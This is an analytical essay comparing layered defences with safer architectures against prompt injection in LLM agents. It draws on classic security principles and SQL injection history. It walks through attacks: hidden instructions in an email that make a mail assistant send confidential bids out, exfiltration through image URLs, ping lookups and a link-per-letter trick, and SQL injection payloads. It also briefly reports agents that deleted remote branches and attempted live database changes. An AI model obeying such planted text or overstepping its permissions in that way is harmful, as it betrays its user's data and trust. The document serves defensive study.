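# Layered defences or safer designs for LLM agents: the debate over sandboxes, policies and insecure architecture

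## How agents become insecure, and what the two sides propose

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by repeatedly adding a likely next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. An agent is an LLM connected to tools, so its output can cause actions such as reading files, sending mail or running code. Companies now sell agents that manage inboxes, browse the web and write software, and many of these agents read text written by strangers. Security researchers have known since 2022 that attackers can use such text to take control of an agent, but they disagree about the remedy. One camp surrounds the agent with filters, classifiers, approval prompts and restrictions. The other thinks an agent that needs all these has the wrong design, and that text from strangers should never be able to steer an important action.

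### From text to action

The model cannot access a mailbox by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only outputs a structured request, which ordinary software carries out. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, with the form of input each one takes. If the model's output contains a tool call (the name of a tool plus, say, an address and a message body), the application runs the operation. It then sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's output and the result. This repeats until the model answers without a tool call.

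So the model always proposes an action before the software performs it, and any check on the agent's actions has to happen between those two steps.

Each pass also adds text to the model's input, and that text comes from different sources. The developer wrote the standing instructions, the user typed the request, and a stranger may have written the web page or email that a tool fetched. Software joins all of it into one sequence. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) concede in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* that current models do not rigorously separate these parts. A developer can put markers around an email to show where it starts and ends, but the markers are also tokens in the same sequence. David C goes further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, arguing that a database engine distinguishes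 commands from stored data, whereas a language model only predicts the next token.

Untrusted input is any content that someone other than the user or the system's operator could have written or altered. Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that causes the agent to act for the text's author instead of its user. The software developer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Microsoft (2025) notes that a plain text file is enough to carry an injection, and that an attacker can hide the instruction from human readers by using white type on a white background or non-printing characters.

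### The mail assistant

A purchasing manager might use a mail assistant that can read her inbox, open her files and send messages in her name. A supplier emails her about a delivery, and she asks the assistant whether the date has changed. Below the signature, in white type, the email also contains instructions for the assistant to find the file comparing this year's bids and send it to an address that resembles that of the supplier's accounts department.

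The theft takes three passes through the loop. The model requests the email, and the software returns all of its text, including the white sentences. The model's input now contains an instruction to find the bids, so it requests the file, and the software opens it because the manager is allowed to open it. The model then requests a message to the attacker's address with the file attached, and the software sends it because the manager is allowed to send mail. The manager reads that her delivery is on schedule. Without stealing a password, the attacker has turned the assistant into what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

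Crude commands hidden in white text often fail against recent models, and attackers have adapted. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025. It reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. In a list of ordinary chores, the sender mentions that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about new employees. Deployed products have had the same weakness. Course slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let one email make Microsoft's Copilot send out files.

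Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The mail assistant has all three because it can read the bids, takes in the supplier's email and has a sending tool. Removing any one of them would stop this particular theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) works through nearly the same case with a hypothetical Email-Bot. If the bot processes mail only from trusted senders, the planted instruction never reaches it. If it runs in a test environment without real data, there is nothing to steal. If it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person has to check each draft, the attacker doesn't receive the data.

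"A way to send data out" includes more than tools made for sending. Microsoft describes an assistant that includes an image in its answer, with the stolen data encoded in the image's web address. The user's browser sends the data to the attacker when it tries to load the image. Data can also leak through a link that the user clicks, or one bit at a time through any tool call whose effects an attacker can observe.

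The trifecta also describes only data theft. An agent can follow an instruction to empty the manager's inbox, or to send her colleagues phishing links under her name, without reading any confidential file. Meta addresses some of these attacks by widening the third property to any ability to change state or communicate externally, and by advising that no agent should combine all three properties in one session without supervision. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a conference talk in which Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security called both frameworks helpful heuristics but said that researchers had already made attacks work with only two of the properties present.

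### Two repairs

The layered repair leaves the assistant all its abilities and adds four checks. First, an input filter scans the supplier's email. The filter is usually a model trained on known attacks, and it can block the email or, as in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, attach a warning to it. Next, an action classifier checks each tool call before the software runs it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that receives only the user's messages and the proposed calls, so a sentence planted in fetched text cannot influence it directly. Here it would compare the manager's question about a delivery date with a proposed call to mail the bids to an unfamiliar address. An approval prompt then shows the manager the message and the recipient and waits for her click. The last check is a list of permitted recipients, and the software refuses to send anything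 to anyone else.

Engineers call this defence in depth, which means using several protective layers so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. The recipient list also serves least privilege, the principle of giving each component only the permissions its present task needs. A question about a delivery date requires no sending, so under a strict reading of that principle the software could switch the sending tool off until the manager asks for something that needs it. Díaz and colleagues recommend roughly this, with permissions that follow the user's current request.

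The redesign assumes that the email will take over whichever model reads it, and tries to make the takeover useless to the attacker. One version, known as the dual-model design, splits the assistant in two. The part that reads the email has no tools and can return only a delivery date, in a field that accepts nothing except dates. A separate part holds the tools and never sees the email. The field is restricted to dates because a free-form summary could carry the attacker's sentences to the part with the tools.

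The other version removes the assistant's ability to send email. The assistant can read anything and write drafts, but the manager sends them herself. Microsoft gives the drafting feature in Outlook as an example. The engineer must also block indirect ways of sending data. If the mail program loads images from addresses in the assistant's answers, for instance, the assistant can still send data out by including it in those addresses.

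Both redesigns limit what the assistant can do. The split assistant cannot handle a request nobody foresaw, such as doing whatever the supplier's attachment asks, and the drafting assistant cannot clear the inbox overnight. Neither redesign stops an attacker from making the assistant give the manager false information, such as a wrong date.

### The case for layers

Supporters of layered defences make their strongest case when they accept their opponents' premise, as Microsoft does in calling indirect prompt injection an inherent risk of the technology. A probabilistic defence, such as a trained classifier or a model's own resistance, stops an attack only with some likelihood. A deterministic defence applies fixed rules in ordinary code, so its decision does not depend on a model's judgement. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they are available. Often they are not, because no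 one has a deterministic way to detect an injection, and fixed rules handle context badly. Code can compare an address with a list, but it cannot work out whether this file ought to go to this supplier today. Díaz and colleagues conclude that fixed restrictions alone severely limit a versatile agent, that a model's judgement alone is too easy to manipulate, and that a usable product needs both.

Redesign is also hard to put into practice, as people who propose their own defences acknowledge. According to *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), redesigned agents offer stronger guarantees than prompt-based defences, but they typically require a changed architecture, special runtimes or hand-written policies, which makes them hard to adopt for agents already in use. *Twin Agent* (2026) says that designs that separate reading from acting significantly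 improve security, but that their workflows are rigid and heavily engineered. Meta expects its own rule to be a poor fit for some of the most wanted uses, such as background processes with nobody present to approve anything.

Another argument is that agents can cause harm without an attacker. Anthropic's log of incidents in which its agents went too far includes one where an agent deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction and another where an agent attempted changes to a live database. Keeping untrusted text away from the agents' tools would not have prevented either incident, but a check on actions applies whatever the cause.

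Layered defences only have to do better than what people would otherwise do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom met one clearly dangerous command among routine permission prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the company's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. That is a large gain for someone who would have clicked "approve" anyway. Combining layers can also give more protection, because the planted text has to pass the filter and then produce an action that a classifier rates as harmless without being given the text. The gain is smaller if the same attacks defeat both.

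Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". According to The Decoder, the company is optimistic that continually finding and responding to attacks will reduce the risk. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service employee. A company assumes that some customers will deceive its staff, so it caps the refunds any one employee can give.

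### The case for changing the design

A filter that catches 95% of attacks lets one in twenty through, and the sender of a malicious email can easily reword it and send it again. Willison calls 95% a failing grade in web application security. He also doubts that telling a model to ignore planted instructions will work every time, since there are endless ways to phrase them. When Anthropic published its 89% figure, Willison observed that the classifier would not have prevented the action in the other 11% of cases. The study's commands were also plainly dangerous, whereas a competent attacker would pick something that looked routine.

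Adding more models to guard the first one may not help much, since each guard that reads the attacker's text is another target. Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, trace the problem to the agent's input stage, which cannot authenticate what it receives. They also object to the usual remedies, in a passage that Willison reprinted, because attackers can add their own delimiters and claim priority for their instructions, and a second model doubles the attack surface.

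The most developed version of this position is *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities. They want engineers to treat the model as an operating system treats any program, enforcing rules from outside it without assuming it will behave well. An authorised person sets those rules, and nothing the agent reads can loosen them. The security argument then still holds if the model is replaced, or if an attacker already controls it. Better training still leaves less for the other defences to stop, but no essential protection depends on it.

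David C repeats a simpler rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The purchasing manager would not let the supplier open her files or send mail as her, so the assistant should lose both abilities once it has read the supplier's email. David C adds that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. The two sides disagree most on this point, because advocates of layered defences can always propose another layer, while advocates of safer designs are prepared to leave an agent unbuilt.

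The two sides recommend many of the same tools. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explicitly invokes defence in depth, and Meta tells developers who satisfy its rule to keep adding layers. Microsoft runs classifiers and also uses code to block known ways of leaking data. The two sides disagree about how much security should depend on a model, or a tired user, noticing that something is wrong.

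### Impossible actions and recognised ones

Both camps use the words "sandbox" and "policy", and this causes much confusion. A sandbox is an enforced boundary that limits which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach. A policy is a rule stating which actions or data flows are allowed, and software checks it before an action runs. Either can serve one of two quite different purposes.

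Suppose the mail assistant's policy forbids any message from leaving once a session has opened an email from outside the company. A few lines of code can enforce that, and the bids then stay where they are whatever the attacker convinces the model of. Adding this rule changes the design, even though the model is the same and the rule sits outside it, because the assistant no longer combines the three elements of the trifecta. Now suppose the policy instead blocks any message that discloses confidential information. Something has to decide whether a table of bids is confidential and whether the message discloses it. If a model decides, a well-worded message may get past it, and the underlying assistant is as exposed as before.

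Product language tends to hide the difference between defences that depend on recognising a harmful action and those that don't. Anthropic lists "hard denies" among the protections in Claude Code, and puts data exfiltration in a category that the classifier "is designed to never approve". Despite this absolute wording, an action will run if the classifier fails to recognise it as exfiltration. The sandbox in the same product can stop an upload to a server outside its boundary without recognising it as exfiltration. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", since each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation.

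This distinction is different from the one between probabilistic and deterministic defences. A filter that deletes every email containing "ignore previous instructions" is deterministic, but it still works only by recognising attacks. David C warns against relying on lists of blocked phrases because attackers can keep rephrasing. The approval prompt combines both kinds of defence. Code guarantees that nothing is sent without a click, but the manager still has to recognise what she is approving.

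The list of permitted recipients stops the agent from mailing the bids to a stranger. But if the thief is the supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox, the address is probably on the list and the bids go out. A restriction can therefore change the design with respect to one harm but not another. It also has to cover every route to the harm. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that Claude Code once asked for approval before many network commands but let `ping`, a tool for testing connections, run freely, so a planted instruction could use it to leak secrets inside address lookups. Fogel, in Poireault's account, describes agents whose own output changed the limits of their sandbox. An engineer can find and close holes like these without guessing how the next malicious email will be worded.

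## What security principles say about layers and design

Engineers had to contain programs they could not trust long before language models existed, and both camps draw on the principles they developed. The usual starting point is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, written when many people shared a single computer and the system had to keep each user's programs away from the others' files. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that testers had tried to break into many of these systems and had succeeded every time. Nobody had a method for building a large system without flaws, so they offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious.

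### The principles of 1975

Least privilege is the best known of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles. They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, since only the few programs that hold a privilege could have misused it.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. This requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, which is a problem for agents. When the assistant asks for the bids file, the file server receives a request from the purchasing manager's account. It cannot determine whether her question or the supplier's white text prompted the request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check. An approval prompt with a "don't ask again" box does this, and the manager may well tick the box before the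 session contains any untrusted text.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it, because mistakes are then easier to notice. If an engineer leaves a legitimate address off a list of permitted recipients, a message bounces and somebody complains. A filter for known injections instead lists what is forbidden, so an attack missing from the list goes through, and in normal use nobody notices.

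Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. Ordinary testing won't reveal improper ways into a system, because normal use doesn't exercise them, so someone has to inspect the protection mechanism line by line. Nobody can inspect a language model that way. The principle also counts against careless layering, because every added layer has to be inspected too.

Defence in depth is not among the eight principles listed in 1975. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, call it the most prominent of the principles that emerged later. The closest of the eight is separation of privilege, the idea behind a safe-deposit box that needs two keys. This helps when different people or programs hold the keys, because deceiving one of them is then not enough to obtain both. Two classifiers that learned from the same attacks and read the same email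 offer less of this protection, because an email that deceives one is likely to deceive the other.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A designer who violates one should review the design and show that the trouble is accounted for or unimportant, so an agent with too many privileges could still be justified. They were stricter about features that only prevent mistakes. Many commercial systems of the time had such features, but Saltzer and Schroeder still classed those systems as unprotected. By that standard, a check that stops an agent from deleting the wrong files is useful, but it isn't a security measure if a hostile email can get around it.

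### Hardy's compiler

The phrase "confused deputy" comes from a story in *The Confused Deputy* that Hardy (1988) calls nearly true. Around 1977, the company Tymshare sold time on shared computers. It kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.

Tymshare's staff then changed the compiler to collect statistics about the language features people used and store them in a file called STAT in the same directory, SYSX. They gave the compiler a licence to write to files in that directory, which also held the billing records in a file called BILL. A customer learned this file's name and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence for SYSX. The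 debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy describes a problem with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons for using them. It could refuse names in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse just the file BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler for each new one. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new permission made some previously secure programs insecure, and each new restriction stopped others from working.

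He attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its licence, with no way to state which one it was using. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare's staff added the licence.

The mail assistant is in the same position as the compiler. The manager's access to her files and outbox corresponds to the licence, the supplier's white text to the file name the customer typed, and the bids to the billing records. The file server checks the assistant's permission and lets it open the file. Filtering the email for suspicious phrases is like programming the compiler to refuse the name BILL. The problem can also arise in the same way, because an assistant that only summarised mail may have been harmless until a developer gave it a sending tool.

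Tymshare first tried a command that let the compiler "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and authorises its use. The compiler would hold one ticket for STAT, and the customer would hand over another for the debugging file. A customer without a ticket for BILL could not gain access to it by typing its name.

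In the mail assistant, the manager's question would produce a ticket to read one supplier's message and another to put an answer on her screen. The white text could mention the bids, but the assistant would have no ticket for them. The difficulty is deciding which tickets a request needs. They are easy to choose for "Has the date changed?", but "sort out the problem with this supplier" could need almost any ticket.

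Hardy's compiler also had separate code for the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could attach a different ticket to each, whereas a language model mixes the manager's words and the supplier's in one sequence. In the NCSC post, David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", and The Record, reporting on the post, adds that the traditional fixes do not apply to LLMs. That is true inside the model, but the software around it can still withhold tickets. Without a ticket for the bids, the model cannot send them, even if it is thoroughly confused.

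Hardy's evidence is one anecdote, and he worked for a company that sold an operating system built on capabilities. He also claims that some systems that added capabilities on top of older mechanisms suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. This bears on the present dispute, but he gives no figures.

### The model as an untrusted program

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies these ideas to agents. It separates the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure, from the rest of the system. The trusted computing base contains the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor, which checks every requested action against the policy and cannot be bypassed. The model is outside it, along with most of its tools and everything they return.

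The monitor can be split between programs, such as a proxy for outgoing traffic and a gateway for tool calls, as long as together they check every action that matters before it happens. These programs should be small and purpose-built, for the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave. The paper also treats the model as a possible attacker of the monitor, which must withstand hostile requests just as an operating system's kernel must withstand hostile programs.

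This division creates a problem for layered defences, because a classifier that decides whether the bids may leave becomes part of the trusted computing base. Nobody has a precise specification of what it should allow, so nobody can prove that it allows the right things. Cryptography also tolerates a small chance of failure, but the difficulty of certain mathematical problems limits that chance, whereas the only evidence for a classifier's reliability is its record on past tests. An engineer can also tighten a written policy safely. If she removes an address from the permitted list, everything the list used to block stays blocked, whereas a retrained classifier may miss some attacks that it used to catch.

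The paper first considers the objection that robust models and model-based defences are enough. It accepts that these defences can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside the model require engineering effort and reduce speed and usefulness. But it argues that model-based defences cannot be the only boundary. Natural-language instructions are ambiguous, so a model that decides what the user has authorised can misinterpret them. Models are also fragile, because the same request can produce different behaviour on different runs, and even a deterministic model can fail when an attacker alters the input. Adding a guard model doesn't remove the problem, because attackers can optimise one part of an attack against the model and another against the guard, then combine them.

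The point about fragility is convincing. The point about ambiguity also applies to the paper's own proposal, because someone has to turn the manager's ambiguous request into a formal policy. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions in advance, but an agent's job changes with each request. If a model writes the policy and misunderstands the request, the monitor will enforce that misunderstanding. The paper acknowledges this and lists checking such policies as an open research problem. The design still helps because software can set the policy before the model reads anything from a stranger. A misunderstanding may still give the assistant too much access, but the supplier can't cause it.

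Penetration testers have reached a similar position from practice. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler imagined a history in which engineers responded to the first web pages in 1991 by inventing the web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious traffic. They kept relying on it as the web grew more complex, and vulnerabilities persisted. He argued that the industry has treated AI in the same way. He described guardrails as statistical measures that belong to defence in depth but should never be the primary control. He showed cases in which he had run his own code inside a client's cloud environment and extracted administrator passwords. These cases prove that such failures happen, but they don't show how common the failures are, because they are a tester's selected successes.

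Brauchler recommends trusting a model only as much as its least trusted input, which amounts to the rule about dropping privileges that David C repeats. He also recommends running every operation through the user's own session, so that a customer cannot use the permissions of a system-wide assistant. The second measure would not help the purchasing manager, because her assistant already acts only with her permissions, which are the ones the thief wants to use.

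### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose the assistant has three layers that depend on recognising an attack: a filter on incoming email, a classifier on tool calls and another classifier on outgoing messages. Each alone lets through 10% of attacks. Most optimism about layers rests on the calculation that, if their failures are independent, an attack passes all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

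Suppose the attacks that pass the filter are well disguised and have a 60% chance of passing each of the other two layers. The probability of passing all three becomes 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 3.6%, which is 36 times as high as before. Each layer can still stop 90% of attacks when an engineer tests it separately, so she can't tell from separate tests which of the two systems she has built.

An attacker can also try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

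| Defence | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10% | 88% | over 99% |
| Three layers, independent failures | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| Three layers, shared weaknesses | 3.6% | 52% | 97% |

If three layers share weaknesses, an attacker needs 19 attempts for an even chance of getting through, compared with about 700 if they don't. Three layers are far better than one in both cases.

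Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the general formula, using pairs of intrusion detectors. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that detector A misses a particular attack x, and let Q_A be the average of that probability over all the attacks that arrive. Define θ_B and Q_B in the same way for detector B. Then:

P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term, the covariance, is high when A and B tend to miss the same attacks. In the example above, the filter and the first classifier together let through 6% of attacks. Independence would account for 1%, and the covariance accounts for the other 5%. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some experiments with redundant software the covariance was much larger than the product. They consider claims of independent failure rarely, if ever, correct, although the redundant systems in those experiments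 were still much more reliable on average than single versions. *The impact of diversity upon common cause failures*, an earlier paper by Littlewood, cites a calculation for a system with three redundant components. Each component could fail 1.8% of the time if failures were independent, but had to fail less than 0.5% of the time once common failures were taken into account.

Covariance can also be negative. Suppose half of all attacks are crude commands and half are polite business emails. If two filters each miss 20% of the polite attacks and none of the crude ones, each misses 10% overall, and 2% of attacks get past both. If the second filter instead misses 20% of the crude attacks and none of the polite ones, it still misses 10% overall, but no attack gets past both. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the two best detectors are not necessarily the best pair, and that each layer should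 be strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others. Engineers therefore need results for each type of attack, because an overall average doesn't show which types each layer misses.

All these averages assume a particular mix of attacks, and the attacker chooses the mix. Against the first pair of filters, she would stop sending crude commands, and her success rate would double from 2% to 4%. Littlewood and Strigini note that intruders who find a hole may exploit it intensively until someone closes it. After a first success, the chance that the next attempt succeeds may then be close to 100%, rather than 3.6%. An agent that misreads an instruction, by contrast, won't keep trying other readings until one gets past the classifier, and its mistakes don't drift towards whatever the classifier overlooks. Layers with overlapping weaknesses can therefore protect well against an agent's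 own mistakes but poorly against an attacker.

Willison describes an attack on coding agents that could produce this kind of overlap. A software package's instructions include a command to fetch some model files before running the tests. The command is malicious, but the instruction reads like ordinary setup advice, and running the command looks like an ordinary setup step. A filter for suspicious text and a classifier for suspicious actions would both have little evidence of the attack.

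### Whether 99% is a failing grade

In September 2025 *The Economist* suggested that AI developers should learn from Victorian engineers, who could not rely on the quality of their iron and so built in more strength than they needed. Willison agreed that developers of software based on language models should think about tolerances and redundancy, but he made an exception for security. In application security, he wrote, "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will find the 1% that gets through. The flaws in Victorian iron were accidental, so the engineers did not have to plan for an adversary looking for the weakest girder.

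The figure can mean that each attempt has a 1% chance of working, in which case an attacker reaches even odds of at least one success after 69 attempts. It can also mean that 1% of possible attacks work every time, in which case she has to find only one and can then use it on every customer of the product. Willison's wording fits the second reading, which is more worrying. Under that reading, moving from 99% to 99.9% may help less than it seems to, because the attacker has to search longer but still needs only one working attack.

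One reply is that attacks cost money. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss this under the name "work factor", the cost of getting round a mechanism compared with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. That is enough to stop someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer making a million guesses a second can try them all in under half a second. The same reasoning applies to agents. If each malicious email costs $50 in fresh domains and effort, a 3.6% success rate means about 28 attempts and $1,400 for each expected success, while a 0.1% rate means $50,000. A rival supplier might pay $1,400 for the bids but not $50,000.

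However, emails usually cost much less than $50, and attackers need not practise on the victim. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it unrealistic to keep the design of any widely distributed system secret. An attacker can subscribe to the same mail assistant, test emails on her own inbox until one works, and send the purchasing manager only that one. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that the work factor is hard to estimate when defeating a mechanism means finding an error in it, because nobody knows how long the search will take. The reply is therefore strongest where failed attempts are visible and have consequences, for example where three blocked emails get the sender's domain banned and prompt a person to investigate.

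The best products may now block well over 99% of attacks. Willison reports a test that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Code's auto mode. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 0.4%. The result is weaker evidence about kinds of attack that weren't tested. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He was also struck by how well frontier models find ways through firewalls when their instructions seem to come from a credible source, so he resolved to work harder on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

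A better reply is that the harm can be limited, as with the refund cap in OpenAI's comparison. With such a cap, a company can treat a 1% failure rate as a business expense, but the same rate would be disastrous if the agent could empty the company's account. Willison similarly advises giving coding agents credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a theft has a small "blast radius". This answers the 99% argument for money and for anything the company can restore from a backup. It does little for secrets, because nobody can cap the damage once a bid comparison has reached a competitor. It also partly concedes the redesign camp's point, since the cap doesn't depend on detecting attacks.

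The remaining reply is that sound designs have bugs too. Willison had admired the fetching tool in Anthropic's Claude chatbot, which would open only web addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, so a planted instruction could not make it open a new address containing stolen data. In July 2026 he described how Ayush Paul bypassed this restriction. The tool also followed links on pages it had already fetched, so Paul made a site with a separate link for each letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name by following them one after another. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following such links.

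A second layer, such as a monitor that detected an assistant opening one-letter pages in sequence, might have raised an alarm before the assistant reached the surname. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on mechanisms that seem logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the whole system. But the repair also shows why advocates of redesign prefer this sort of bug, since no rewording of the web page could reopen that route once Anthropic had removed the feature.

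Willison's grade is therefore right for a filter that is the only protection against a stranger reaching something valuable, but too harsh for a filter in front of a boundary that would hold in most cases on its own.

### When layering is sound engineering

*Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a more demanding form of defence in depth than the term usually suggests. It calls for several barriers along the path to a loss, with no reliance on any single one. The barriers should also differ in kind and include organisational as well as technical ones. Ideally, the early barriers prevent the loss and the later ones contain it. Three classifiers in a row meet the requirement for several barriers but arguably none of the others.

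Brauchler has a quick test for layered defences. An engineer replaces every model in the diagram with an attacker and checks what the attacker can still do. In the layered version of the mail assistant, this removes the filter and the action classifier, because both are models. The list of permitted recipients and the approval prompt remain, though the prompt's value depends on how closely the manager is paying attention. If the company can tolerate the damage that is still possible, the removed layers were reducing a risk it could accept. If it can't, one of those layers was the primary control, even if the documentation describes it differently.

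Zhang and colleagues sketch a system that arranges its layers with this in mind. A long-lived agent keeps the user's personal data and never communicates with outside parties. For each task, it creates a temporary agent that receives only the data a separate component selects as necessary and is discarded afterwards. That selection is adaptive and can be wrong, so a firewall with fixed rules checks everything that passes between the temporary agent and the outside world. Zhang and colleagues argue for several layers because no existing measure offers a formal guarantee. Their argument is strongest for this arrangement, in which the layers fail in different ways and the fixed layer comes after the adaptive one. It gives much less support to adding another model of the same type.

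The layers also need testing together. NIST warns that nobody can infer a combination's trustworthiness from that of its parts, and the covariance term is one reason. For agents, this means attacking the complete product with full knowledge of its defences and recording which types of attack get through. It also means accounting for each layer's drawbacks. A new guard model needs maintenance, produces false alarms and takes attention from the other layers, and if it has tools, it gives the attacker another potential confused deputy to exploit. NIST acknowledges that the drawbacks of diversity may outweigh its benefits.

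Suppose the purchasing manager's company blocks all outgoing messages and web requests from any session that has read outside mail. The filter is still useful for catching, say, an email that would make the assistant report a false delivery date, and the company can tolerate a few misses. Without that block, the same filter with the same score is the only thing preventing the bids from leaking, and the supplier can keep sending emails until one gets through.

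## What happened with earlier insecure designs

Attackers used data to take control of other people's programs long before language models existed. The designs of web applications, C programs and web browsers all allowed this. In each case, engineers first put protections around the design and later changed the design itself. There are figures on what happened next for web applications and C programs.

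### SQL injection

The purchasing manager's company might run a website where suppliers search for their own bids. Behind it is a database that takes commands in SQL, the usual language for querying databases. The site's code builds each command by pasting in the name that the visitor typed:

```sql
SELECT item, price FROM bids WHERE supplier = 'Acme'
```

A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a name produces a different command:

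```sql
SELECT item, price FROM bids WHERE supplier = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after the x ends the name early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Because one always equals one, every row meets the condition, and the visitor gets all the rival bids.

Programmers first tried to clean the input. One method, escaping, doubles each quotation mark so that the database treats it as a character in the name. That stops the attack above, but it doesn't help where the command expects a number, as in `WHERE bid_id = 42`, because the attacker can type `42 OR 1=1` without using any quotation marks. Filters that remove suspicious words can also be bypassed. If a filter deletes `OR`, the attacker types `OORR`, and the deletion leaves `OR` behind. Filters can also block legitimate input, as when one that rejects apostrophes rejects the name O'Brien. The US Cybersecurity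 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), accept that cleaning the input prevents some attacks, but they call it brittle and hard to enforce across a large body of code.

The prepared statement took a different approach. The programmer writes the command with a gap in it:

```sql
SELECT item, price FROM bids WHERE supplier = ?
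```

*Formal Analysis of Vulnerabilities of Web Applications Based on SQL Injection* (2016) explains that this works in two steps. The database first prepares the command with the gap still empty, which fixes what the command will do. The program then sends the name separately, and the database treats it only as data. If the name is `x' OR '1'='1`, the database looks for a supplier with exactly that name and finds none, so the attack fails without any part of the system having to recognise it.

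The placeholders in a prepared statement accept only values, so a programmer who lets visitors choose which column to sort by has to build that part of the command another way, preferably from a fixed list of columns. Prepared statements also don't check whether a value is true, so a supplier can still enter a false price.

### Why the fix did not end the flaw

MySQL, a widely used database, introduced prepared statements in June 2004. Nineteen years later, the criminal group Cl0p used SQL injection to steal data from organisations that used MOVEit, a file-transfer product. The security company Emsisoft counted 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people affected, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024).

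How common SQL injection is today depends on what one counts. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), an annual ranking by an American non-profit that catalogues software flaws, puts it second, up from third the year before. The number of SQL injection records rose by almost 1,000, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). Some of that increase may come from more complete labelling, since publishers named the type of weakness in 67% of all records, up from 53%. David C, however, says SQL injection is now rare in websites, though he gives no figure.

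Both could be right. MITRE counts flaws in products, so a flaw in an obscure WordPress plugin counts as much as one in a program running on a million sites. Attackers also seem to exploit SQL injection less than its rank suggests. It falls outside the top ten in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights*, which ranks weaknesses by known exploitation. First place goes to a related flaw, in which a program inserts untrusted text into an operating-system command.

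The simplest reason the flaw survived is that the unsafe method still works. A programmer who pastes names into commands gets correct results for every honest visitor. Nothing forces her to stop, and she may never have heard of the alternative. *A UK Case Study on Cybersecurity Education and Accreditation* (2019) cites an analysis of the database textbooks used at 44 leading American computer science departments. Five of the seven books, used at 30 of the departments, did not mention SQL injection. An editor's note in the SANS Institute's *Secure by Design Alert* (2024) blames commercial pressure, on the grounds that "Ship Fast" will always beat "Secure by Design".

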